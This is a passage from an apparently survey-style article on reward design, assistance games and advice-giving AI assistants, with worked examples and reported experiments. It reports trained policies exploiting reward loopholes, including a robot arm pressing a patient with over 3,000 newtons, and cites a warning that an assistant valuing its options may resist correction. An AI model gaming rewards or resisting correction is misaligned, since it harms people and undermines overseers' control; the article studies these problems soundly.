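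Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They were trying to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who had compared pairs of video clips. Everyone saw 15 of these pairs and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the alignment score.

| | With the score | Without it |
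|---|---|---|
| Average rate of landing on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

People given the score also reported a 30 percent lower workload. The groups were very small and the landing rates varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It is still striking that such a simple aid helped, because the other group could have worked out the score from their screens.

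Tuning the eight weights by hand took 44 adjustments, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn them from all 148 of the researcher's comparisons. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, about as often as those with hand-tuned weights and the score. Agents trained with the game's own reward function did so 100 percent of the time. In two other simulated tasks, where a neural network learned the reward from people's ratings, agents also did far worse than with the standard rewards. In Hopper, which involves a one-legged robot, they scored 1,011, compared with 2,540 with the standard reward.

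In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the learning method produced faster laps than the standard reward, averaging 270.7 seconds against 276.0. However, the researchers had labelled those comparisons automatically by lap time, so the result shows that the method can learn a clear goal but doesn't show whether it can cope with a driver's mixed feelings.

A high score also reflects only the pairs people have compared. In the queue example, the day-tripper's formula would score a perfect 1 on trips A, B and C, but the assistant would still book trip D.

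Shi and Knox's framework, introduced in the first section, is meant to prevent such omissions before anyone sets a weight. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both matter because they save time, so Shi and Knox replace them with trip duration in seconds. The formula then measures the result people want, without hinting at how to drive or counting the same delay twice.

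The framework then builds a graph of which measurements cause which others and finds the cheapest set that covers them all. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or all its causes are covered. The number of comparisons needed to fit the weights grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Shi and Knox illustrate the steps with driving examples but report no experiment or user test. One example shows how hard the middle step is. To capture "minimize collisions", they suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). A car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on both. They recommend using several measures when an optimiser could exploit a single one, but the designer still has to recognise that risk. The comparison step also assumes every answer is correct.

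### When language models write the rewards

Language models now do much of the trial and error. A model reads a description of the task, writes several reward functions in code, and revises them after seeing how agents trained on them behave. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published versions of this process and two new ones on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. A typical search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, which is about ten times as many attempts as Booth and colleagues' participants made.

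The results can be better than those from handwritten rewards, but policies with high scores didn't always behave as people wanted. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips, including 67 of policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 achieved at least 75 percent of the reference reward, the handwritten function supplied with the task. The researchers judged all nine unnatural, with the humanoids flailing frantically.

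The panel was very small, with only two raters, and both had helped write the paper. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They often disagreed about what looked natural on other tasks but hardly ever on the humanoid, where 70 of their 73 ratings were the lowest possible.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the researchers' taste. They programmed two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the nine. The reference reward for walking combines an upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort. Its designer presumably assumed that a walker would face forwards and put one foot in front of the other. The reference reward, which the researchers used to measure success, therefore had loopholes, as did the language model's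 reward.

Another task was to scratch a patient's itch with a robot arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward function based on human preferences.

More rounds of revision didn't bring the formulas closer to the reference rewards. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best formula and the reference, ignoring differences due to potential shaping. Between the first and last rounds, this distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. The search improved the trained policies without recovering the reference formula. That may be harmless if the policy is all anyone needs, but it is a reason to retest a formula before using it with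 another learning algorithm or in a new environment.

Some methods replace the reference reward with a model that rates the robot's performance from images. One such model was about as accurate as human raters on low-scoring policies, but on high-scoring ones its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost twice theirs. Images also leave out things like contact force, so even an accurate model could miss a robot arm that was hurting someone. In some clips the camera angle hid the outcome, and the model scored them anyway. The researchers later noticed this and rendered the clips again.

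## What is lost when the questions end before the action begins?

Even if the user answers every question accurately, asking all the questions first can be worse than spreading them through the task. The assistant can't start the task until the questions end. Once it starts, it can't ask about a problem that comes up or learn from what the user does.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, treats asking first as two separate modules, one for learning and one for acting. It recommends combining them so that the assistant can plan its questions and actions together. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained the argument on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning.

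### The assistance game

The combined problem is an assistance game, in which the user and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the user knows the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a definition that differs from an ordinary MDP in three ways:

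- At each step, the user takes an action u and the assistant takes an action a. What happens next depends on both.
- The reward is R(s, u, a; θ). Here θ stands for whatever the assistant doesn't know about the user's wishes, such as the day-tripper's k.
- The assistant starts with a probability distribution over θ.

Both players try to maximize the same expected total:

J = expected value of Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · R(sₜ, uₜ, aₜ; θ)

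The user's policy can depend on θ, but the assistant's policy can depend only on what it has seen so far. In this game, asking a question is one of the assistant's actions, and answering is one of the user's.

Asking first is the same game with two restrictions. The user supplies information but does none of the task, and the assistant must ask all its questions before taking any other action. An assistant without these restrictions could still choose to ask everything at the start, so its best policy is at least as good as the best policy for asking first, if its model of the user is right.

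### Making the crust before asking about the filling

Shah's main example on TalkRL is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie.

To see how much this saves, suppose Alice gets home at six and the three fillings are equally likely. Making the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another. The right pie is worth 9 points and a wrong one 3, minus one point for each hour Alice waits after six.

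| Plan | Pie ready at | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start at four | six | 5 |
| Ask at six, then start | eight | 7 |
| Make the crust at five, ask at six | seven | **8** |

A robot that asks all its questions before acting can follow either of the first two plans, but not the third, because that plan has a question in the middle.

Alternating between the two modules wouldn't fix this. Shah and colleagues considered an assistant that switches between, say, ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting, and concluded that it doesn't work because the modules still don't share information. In the kitchen, the acting module wouldn't have the information that an answer was coming at six, so it wouldn't stop after the crust. It would add whichever filling seemed best and score 5.

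Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work out what an assistant should do while it waits. They assume that the user will reveal the whole reward function at some random time and that the assistant can learn nothing before then. If the chance of this happening is p at every step, the assistant should follow the best policy for an MDP with the reward

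R′(s) = (1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average best value from s)

Both averages are over the reward functions that the assistant considers possible. The first term favours states that are good on average now, while the second favours states from which the assistant could still do well whatever the user turns out to want. Turner and colleagues compare this to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of likely orders.

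If the answer may never come, keeping options open is less attractive. Suppose the robot could use the same flour for a crumble, which would be ready at six and worth 6 points whichever fruit Alice had in mind. Making the crust earns 8 points if she answers at six and an average of 4 if she doesn't, because the robot then has to guess the filling. So the crust is better only if the chance of an answer is above one half. Turner and colleagues prove that as the expected wait grows without limit, the assistant can't do better than maximize the average reward, which is what the paperclip robot in the first section did.

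They also warn that an assistant that values its own options may prevent people from correcting it, since a correction could stop it from pursuing its current goal.

### Questions that may never be needed

Shah also describes a household robot that tries to learn its owner's complete reward function. It asks what time they like to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. The answers are all part of the reward function, but the robot could work out that the last one is unlikely to matter only by using the module that plans its actions.

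The interview methods described earlier can also skip questions that wouldn't affect the plan, so this argument against asking first is weaker than it seems.

Timing matters when a question is relevant only if something unlikely happens. Suppose ten things could go wrong on the day trip, such as a museum closing early, and each has a 5 percent chance. If one happens, knowing what the user wants improves the day by 2 points on average. Each question lowers the day's score by 0.3 points.

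- Asking all ten questions in advance costs 3 points.
- Asking none and guessing on the day loses 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 point on average.
- Asking only when something goes wrong costs 10 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.15 points on average.

Before the trip, each answer is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points, so an assistant following the value-of-information rule would not ask. On the day, the same answer is worth 2 points. Being able to wait saves 0.85 points compared with the best an assistant that asks first can do, as long as the user can answer their phone.

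### Learning from what the user does

An assistant can also learn without asking. In another of Shah's kitchen examples, a robot is loading the dishwasher when the user starts gathering ingredients for a pie. The robot infers what the user is doing and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. An assistant with separate modules could watch the user bake one day and help the next time, but couldn't do both in the same session.

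Suppose Alice comes home and takes apples out of the fridge before the robot has asked anything. She would do this with probability 0.9 if she wanted an apple pie and 0.1 if she wanted another kind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants an apple pie rises from 0.33 to 0.82. If we ignore the delay, a guess is now worth 7.9 points instead of 5, so asking would gain 1.1 points instead of 4.

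*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) tested this kind of learning in a small grid with ten objects of two kinds. Only the user, played by a second program, was told which kind to collect, so the assistant had to work it out by watching the user. In one version, the pair also lost 0.4 points whenever the user moved.

| | Joint reward, free movement | Joint reward, 0.4 per user move |
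|---|---|---|
| User alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that learns by watching | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that knows the target from the start | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a high penalty, the user did very little and the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. An assistant with no memory of earlier steps did much worse in that version, with a joint reward of 2.0.

The last row shows the score if the assistant asked first and the user could answer accurately with no effort. Learning by watching scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower, so a user who could name the right kind of object with almost no effort should do that. Watching is more useful when the user's wishes are hard to put into a few words. Woodward and colleagues also tested the approach with human users, who scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone.

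### A correct model of the user

All these gains depend on the assistant interpreting the user correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that in an assistance game, what the assistant learns from a user's action depends on the user's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely that action was for each possible goal.

Suppose Alice often eats an apple after work, so she takes apples out with probability 0.6 even when she wants another pie. The probability that she wants apple pie should then rise only to 0.43. A robot that still assumes 0.1 instead of 0.6 will raise it to 0.82 and may start peeling. This is the same kind of error as assuming the wrong choice model for a comparison, but here the user may not know that they have "answered" anything.

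Laidlaw and colleagues tried several ways of predicting what people do, and their best models combined imitation of human behaviour with planning. De Peuter and Kaski have the assistant infer the user's biases during the task.

The standard game also assumes that the user knows θ from the start, so it doesn't describe the shopper who has never heard of lyocell. But an assistant that can talk to them throughout the task at least has more chances to explain what lyocell is.

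### Planning with an unknown goal

Shah and colleagues' argument is about assistants that play the game optimally, but it doesn't settle how to build one. If the assistant has a fixed model of the user, it can treat the game as a POMDP in which θ is a hidden part of the state. To solve the POMDP exactly, it has to track the probability of every possible reward function and plan for every way those probabilities might change. Turner and colleagues note that this is PSPACE-hard in general, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. An assistant that asks first only has to solve an ordinary MDP once the questions are over, which can be done efficiently.

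According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft. Every correct block placed or removed earns one point, and every mistake loses one.

The assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict rewards and the user's next actions, then searches through possible sequences of moves. Laidlaw and colleagues first tested it with a simulated user on houses that were not in its training data:

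| | Share of house completed | User's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of a standard learning method (PPO) | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | **80%** | **158** | **27%** |

In a study with real players, AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

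Some of the assistant's behaviour resembles the kitchen examples. When a player outlined a foundation, the assistant dug it out, which requires little knowledge of the finished house. After the assistant built the walls one block too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest. An interview before the game would have had to cover wall height explicitly.

The task suits this approach, though. The assistant had trained on many other houses from the same collection, so it already had a good idea of what people build. Its mistakes were also easy to undo, unlike a non-refundable booking.

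In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same pair plays repeatedly. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint policies in hindsight would have earned.

### Acting first and letting the user correct the result

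In some tasks, the assistant may not need to ask anything, because the user can correct a wrong result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to language models. Its assistant estimates the value of asking a question and the value of acting immediately, which includes what it could learn from a correction, and picks the option with the higher value.

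In the earlier train-ticket example, the assistant was 90 percent sure which train the user wanted, but asking was still better than booking (9.7 points against 9) because the user couldn't exchange the ticket. If the user can exchange it and lose only 1 point, booking now is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 points, so the assistant should book. Booking now stays better until an exchange loses the user more than 3 points.

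Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on household tasks in which simulated users had unstated preferences. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also beat one that always asked, by around 6 percent. In a separate question-answering task where users could correct the answer, it often estimated that asking in advance had no benefit.

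The method looks only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided giving the assistant a perfect model of the user by having it predict answers with a language model that behaved differently from the one playing the user. But the simulated user judged every answer against its true intent. Real people may not check as carefully, especially if the assistant has just asked them what they want.

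### People check less after answering questions

Zheng and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 180 people. Each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of the participants, an assistant asked two questions about their preferences before recommending a plan. The others got a plan immediately.

Each plan covered three smaller decisions, each with a stated requirement. One of the participant's three plans met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant might say they wanted to install the lock themselves. A faulty plan would respect that preference but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive, although the instructions required installation within one week. Participants could find every fault by comparing the plan with the instructions on the same screen.

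People who had answered questions reviewed the plan for 55 seconds on average, against 81 seconds for the others. They then took less time to decide whether they wanted changes, and more often accepted the plan as it was:

| Plans accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans | 39% | 52% |
| Fault in a part the assistant had asked about | – | **60%** |
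| Fault in the part it had not asked about | – | 43% |

People who got questions accepted faults in the part without a question at close to the same rate as people who got no questions, so most of the extra acceptance was in the parts they had discussed with the assistant. When they asked for changes, they also named the fault less often in those parts, in 23 percent of cases compared with 37 percent.

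The questions also had benefits. People who answered them felt the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied with it. They asked for changes to suit their preferences in 11 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent in the other group. Most didn't find answering much extra effort. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups.

These benefits make the acceptance rates harder to interpret. Without questions, the plan followed randomly chosen preferences, so people sometimes rejected a plan because it didn't suit them, not because they had found the fault. This probably explains part of the gap between 39 and 52 percent. People in the group without questions named the fault in 38 percent of faulty plans, compared with 30 percent in the group with questions, but that difference could be due to chance.

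Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations for the reduced checking. People may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or they may look less closely at a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the parts people were asked about were also the parts that matched their answers. Familiarity with the topic may also have made reading faster.

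The participants had no personal stake in the decisions, and the plans were only about 200 words long. All the faults were broken requirements, which are relatively easy to spot. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a fault of this kind but only one found a factual error. The experiment compared asking two questions in advance with asking none, so it doesn't show whether people would check more carefully if the same questions came partway through the task.

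Still, the result is a problem for an assistant that asks first and relies on the user to approve its plan. An accurate answer about who will install the lock may make the user less likely to notice that the lock will arrive too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant run extra checks on the parts of the plan it asked about. It could also ask another question after presenting the plan, to get the user to compare the plan with their requirements. They haven't tested either idea, and the extra question would take more of the user's time.

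## How does asking first compare with giving advice?

An assistant that gives advice doesn't need to interview the user first, because it learns from how the user responds to its suggestions. The user also keeps control, so if the assistant is wrong about what they want, it makes a bad suggestion rather than a bad booking.

De Peuter and Kaski call this AI-advised decision-making and test it against asking first. Their assistant suggests actions by asking "Have you considered doing a?", where a might be adding a museum to the day trip. They argue that the user can consider a suggestion with little effort and quickly dismiss a bad one.

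### How a user responds to a suggestion

To choose suggestions and learn from the responses, the assistant needs a model of the user. De Peuter and Kaski assume that the user decides in two steps. The user starts by picking the best action they can think of:

P(user thinks of a) ∝ p(a) · exp(β₁ · Q(a))

Q(a) is the user's own estimate of the long-run value of a, and p(a) is a prior probability that can favour some actions over others. The user then compares this action with the suggestion a′ and switches with probability

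P(switch from a to a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

Both formulas are versions of the softmax. β₂ is larger than β₁ because comparing two actions is easier than searching through all of them. In the day-trip experiment, β₂ was ten times as large as β₁.

The three trips from the first section are worth 5.0 (A), 4.5 (B) and 5.5 (C) to the user. Suppose β₁ is 1 and p(a) is the same for each trip.

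| Suggestion | β₂ | Chance that the user takes C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% | 5.16 |
| C | 10 | 99.8% | 5.50 |
| B | 10 | 51% | 5.16 |
| B | 1 | 37% | 4.97 |

A good suggestion gains the user about a third of a point, while a bad one does almost no harm as long as β₂ is 10. An assistant that asked first and then booked B by mistake would leave the user with 4.5 points. But as the last row shows, a user who judges suggestions no better than they search for trips is worse off with bad advice than with none.

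### Learning wishes and biases together

Q(a) is only the user's estimate, and it may be wrong. In the day-trip experiment, about half of the simulated users had an anchoring bias against large changes to their plan. They refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route, however much they would have enjoyed it.

The assistant therefore has to infer the user's reward function and biases at the same time. After each decision, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

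P(reward, bias | action) ∝ P(action | suggestion, reward, bias) · P(reward, bias)

Suppose the assistant suggests a gallery two kilometres away and the user declines. The user may not like art, or may have an anchoring bias. Before making the suggestion, the assistant gave each possibility a probability of one half and treated the two as independent. Users without the bias accept a gallery with probability 0.9 if they like art and 0.1 if they don't, and users with the bias never accept a distant one.

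- After the refusal, the probability that the user likes art falls from 50 to 37 percent, and the probability of an anchoring bias rises to 67 percent.
- The assistant then suggests a gallery around the corner, and the user accepts. The probability that they like art rises to 84 percent, and the probability of a bias to 85 percent.

An assistant that ignored possible bias would have put the chance that the user likes art at 10 percent after the refusal and back at only 50 percent after the acceptance.

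This works because the assistant knows what form the bias could take. De Peuter and Kaski cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observing a person's behaviour isn't always enough to separate their biases from their reward function. If the list of possible biases is wrong, the assistant may attribute a refusal to a preference the user doesn't have.

### Choosing what to suggest

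The assistant's problem is itself an MDP, in which the actions are suggestions. A suggestion changes the state only through what the user does next:

P(next state s′ | s, a′) = Σ P(user takes a | s, a′) · T(s′ | s, a)

The sum is over the user's possible actions. The first factor depends on the user's reward function and biases, so the assistant doesn't know which MDP it is in. It plans by tree search, simulating many possible futures:

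1. Draw one possible user, with a reward function and biases, from the current beliefs.
2. Simulate a short series of suggestions and this user's responses. At each point, try the suggestion a′ with the highest value of Q̄(a′) + c · √(log N / n(a′)). Here Q̄ is its average score so far, N is the number of earlier visits to this point in the tree, and n(a′) is how many of them tried a′.
3. Score the result with the drawn user's reward function and update the averages.
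4. Repeat, then make the suggestion with the best average score.

The square root favours suggestions that the search has rarely tried. The tree also accounts for future learning. Users who would accept a suggestion go down one branch and users who would refuse it go down another, so each branch's next suggestion suits the users in it. A suggestion that divides users well can therefore score highly even if many would refuse it.

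In the day-trip experiment, the search ran 750,000 simulations, and helping one simulated user took about ten hours of processor time on average. The asking-first baseline took about two and a half hours to learn from the answers and another 23 minutes to plan a trip.

### The day-trip experiment

In this test, each of the 100 sights belonged to some of 20 topics, and each user liked some of the topics. A user's interest in a sight was the share of its topics that they liked. The value of a trip was a product of two scores:

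value = (Σ visit time × interest) / 720 minutes × willingness to pay

Willingness to pay was 1 for a free trip, fell to one half when the admission charges reached the user's personal limit, and approached 0 as charges rose further. To plan well, the assistant had to learn both the user's topics and this limit.

De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with four baselines:

- **No help:** the user plans the trip alone.
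- **Asking first:** the user compares pairs of day trips, and the assistant then plans the whole trip.
- **Watching first:** the user makes some edits alone, then the assistant starts again from an empty trip and plans it all.
- **Partial automation:** the assistant plans the trip but can hand single decisions back to the user.

They also tested a hybrid assistant that could either suggest a change or edit the trip directly. Each user edit or answer to a query counted as one interaction. They ran the experiment with 75 simulated users and compared the value of the trips after up to 30 interactions.

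From 18 interactions onward, users with an advising assistant had significantly better trips than users with any baseline. Advice starts slowly because the user adds one sight at a time. After five interactions, an advised user has at most five sights on the list, while an assistant that has asked five questions can fill the whole day. The hybrid avoids this delay by adding sights itself, and it was ahead of every baseline from 8 interactions onward.

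The hybrid could also get around the anchoring bias. It often had part of a trip in place before its first suggestion, so more sights were within 500 metres of the route. But the user can't stop it from making a bad edit.

In another 50 runs, none of the users had the bias, and the assistant had this information. Advice then overtook all the baselines after 9 interactions instead of 18, and the hybrid had no significant advantage over advice alone. The bias had limited what the assistant could usefully suggest without limiting the automated planners.

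Inferring the bias also helped. When some users had it, the standard assistant identified it with 95 percent accuracy after two interactions. After 11, it did significantly better than a version that assumed nobody had the bias and one that assumed everybody did.

The advising assistant estimated the reward function slightly better than the baselines did, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain the results. They mainly credit the user's ability to ignore bad suggestions. When an automated planner has the wrong reward function, its errors directly affect the trip.

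### The inventory experiment

The other test used the bakery-like business from the first section. The user makes three products and chooses how much of each to produce in each of 50 periods. Unsold stock costs money to store, and running out loses future business. The assistant doesn't know the profit on each product or the size of these two costs. The simulated users planned for a single demand figure, which was too high for optimists and too low for pessimists.

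These are the average total rewards over 20 runs, with later rewards discounted:

| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| No help | 123.7 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| Watching first, then automation | 165.6 |
| Advice with some automation | 175.0 |
| Advice | **185.5** |
| Automation with the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice significantly outperformed the methods that had to learn the reward function, and it did nearly as well as automation with the true reward function. Inferring the user's optimism or pessimism added about ten points to its score, as a version that assumed no bias scored 175.5.

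However, the table doesn't include asking first. De Peuter and Kaski left it out because questions before the start don't fit a business that is already running and needs decisions in every period. That reasonably describes some businesses, but a baker could answer questions the evening before. The reward function consists of five numbers. If the baker's answers revealed them exactly, the assistant would score 187.6, slightly more than with advice, and the baker would make none of the 50 production decisions. The experiment therefore shows that advice beats watching first in this task, but not that it beats asking first.

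The table also leaves out the user's effort. An advised user makes all 50 decisions, while the watching-first assistant takes over after 10. The extra 40 decisions earned about 20 points, or half a point each, so a user who would give up more than half a point to avoid making a decision would prefer the automated result.

For users who want to do very little, the best method was to automate from the start, based on the assistant's prior beliefs about what users want. Partial automation effectively did this, since it never handed a decision back to the user, and it still scored 163.1. Watching the user for 10 periods added only 2.5 points. The hybrid was the best method from 19 interactions until the very end, when pure advice overtook it.

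### Is the comparison fair to asking?

Some features of the day-trip experiment helped the asking-first baseline. The simulated users compared trips by their true value, with occasional random errors but none of the systematic errors described in earlier sections. The anchoring bias affected their edits but not their answers, whereas a real person who resists large changes to a plan might also reject an unfamiliar trip in a comparison. With more realistic answers, the baseline would probably have done worse.

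The assistant's way of choosing questions worked against it. It chose them by information gain, so it could ask about tastes that didn't affect the trip. A regret-based method might have planned an equally good trip with fewer questions.

The experiment also treated an answer and an edit as equally demanding. An advised user has to search through up to 100 sights and then consider a suggestion to make one edit, while a user answering a query has to compare two complete trips and pick one. Nobody measured which is harder. If an edit takes twice as much effort, 18 edits should be compared with 36 answers, but the experiment stopped at 30.

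The way the assistants stored their beliefs may have mattered more. With 20 topics, there are about a million combinations of likes and dislikes, even before counting the limit on spending. In every method that learned, the assistant kept a list of only 1,024 possible users and never replaced any of them, so the list could not cover all possible reward functions. Late in the runs, the assistants were confident but still had large errors.

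Advice should do best in this situation, because the user can correct the assistant's mistakes. The situation is also partly a limitation of the program, since an asking-first assistant that added better candidates as the answers came in might have planned better trips from the same questions. The experiment is good evidence that advice handles a wrong reward function better, but weaker evidence that it would outperform the best available interview.

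Both approaches need a reward class, and De Peuter and Kaski list the difficulty of defining one among their limitations. An error in the class does less damage when the assistant only gives advice. Suppose the class has no feature for queues. An assistant that asked first would book trip D, while an advising assistant would only suggest it, and the user could see the four hours of queuing and refuse. But the advising assistant couldn't attribute the refusal to the queues, so it might conclude that the user dislikes the sights on that trip.

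The advising assistant had a further advantage in these tests because its model of the user had the right form. The simulated users decided in two steps, as the model assumed, and their biases were among those the assistant considered. The asking-first assistant also had the right formula for its users' answers, but relied on it far less. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test either approach with a wrong user model, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of real people.

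### When good suggestions make things worse

An assistant that asks first no longer has to predict what the user will do once its questions end. An assistant that gives advice still has to, even if it knows the reward function perfectly, because the user may follow only some of its suggestions.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In a version of its example, a hiker can take an easy path worth 0.5 points or a ridge path that leads to a fork. Turning right at the fork is worth 1 point and turning left is worth −1. Without help, the hiker takes the easy path. If they reached the fork, they would choose at random and score 0 on average.

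The best plan is to take the ridge and turn right. Suppose the assistant suggests both steps, and the hiker accepts each suggestion with probability a.

- With probability 1 − a, the hiker ignores the suggestion to take the ridge, and scores 0.5 on the easy path.
- With probability a, they reach the fork. They then accept the suggestion to turn right with probability a and score 1. Otherwise they choose at random, for an average of 0.

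The average score is therefore (1 − a)/2 + a².

| Acceptance rate a | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (no help) | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.6875 |
| 1 | 1 |

At an acceptance rate of 0.25, the hiker scores 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.4375, which is less than they would have scored without help. Advice improves the result only if the hiker accepts more than half of the suggestions. Each suggestion is correct as part of the whole plan, but the assistant leads the hiker to a place where they need its help and may reject its advice.

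The loss can be much larger in a longer task. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) prove that for any acceptance rate between 0 and 1, recommending the optimal policy can be arbitrarily worse than giving no advice. In their example, as in the hike, the recommendations lead to an unfamiliar situation where the user's own habits do lasting damage. Such a situation could be a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing.

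The assistant can avoid this problem by planning for the user's actual behaviour. If it knows how often the user accepts suggestions and what they do otherwise, it can include both in the transition probabilities and solve an ordinary MDP. The hiker's assistant would then recommend the easy path whenever a is below one half. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that recommendations computed this way never make the user worse off than their usual policy. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant also plans around predicted responses, so it can avoid the problem if its user model is right.

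Dieckow and Murena's assistant learns the user's habits, and how often the user accepts its suggestions, during the task. They tested it on a small grid, where landmarks attracted or repelled simulated users on the way to a target. When users accepted at most 30 percent of suggestions, the assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the optimal action, and about as well as one that knew the user's behaviour from the start. In a version where users became less willing to accept suggestions over time, it saved its suggestions for the critical moments.

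Greatly overestimating how often the user would accept was the most damaging error, so a designer who isn't sure should assume a low acceptance rate. All the users in these tests were simulated, and the assistant knew the reward function.

### Suggestions that are hard to judge

Users also reject good suggestions because they can't easily tell that they are good. A programmer might accept a small correction to their code but refuse a complete reorganisation, since checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include this cost in the probability that the user accepts:

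P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)]))

ΔV is the value the suggestion would add, and d is the suggestion's distance from the current plan. The function g turns this distance into a difficulty, ρ measures how much that difficulty deters the user, and κ is a reliability parameter like β. The user is more likely to accept than refuse only if ΔV exceeds ρ · g(d).

For example, suppose each step away from the current plan adds one point of value, the difficulty is the square of the distance, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5.

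| Distance | Added value | Evaluation cost | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | **12.1** |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The last column is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a single answer depends on ρ. It equals κ² · g(d)² · p · (1 − p), where p is the chance of acceptance. Small changes are uninformative because everyone can judge them easily, and huge ones are uninformative because everyone refuses them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative suggestion is one the user will probably reject. An assistant that always makes the suggestion most likely to be accepted would therefore learn slowly what this user can handle.

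A rejection is also weaker evidence of what the user wants than it looks. Suppose the assistant thinks the change at distance 3 is equally likely to add 3 points or nothing, and the user refuses it. If the assistant ignores the evaluation cost, the probability that the change adds 3 points drops from 50 to 9 percent. If it includes the cost, the probability drops only to 45 percent, because this user would usually refuse such a large change anyway. The assistant should therefore suggest a smaller change in the same direction next.

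In a simulated task, an assistant could make five suggestions to guide a user to whichever of four goals the user preferred. When suggestions were hard to evaluate, a planner that looked two suggestions ahead succeeded 51.5 percent of the time. A planner that accounted for this difficulty but looked only one suggestion ahead succeeded 21.5 percent of the time. When distant suggestions were easier to evaluate, looking further ahead did not help.

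A second task tested whether the benefit came from learning. The planner could suggest one of two goals immediately or start with a smaller suggestion to find out which goal the user preferred. It always started with the smaller suggestion and succeeded 81.5 percent of the time. A planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the response succeeded 55.5 percent of the time.

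The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so these numbers show what the planner can gain if the formula is right. Measuring distance is also harder outside a simulation. In code, for instance, a one-line change can affect the whole program and be very hard to check.

The effort of evaluating advice doesn't clearly favour asking first, because users also have to evaluate the options in a comparison. A user who compares two complete day trips has more to take in than one who considers adding a single museum. De Peuter and Kaski included neither kind of effort.

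### Evidence from people

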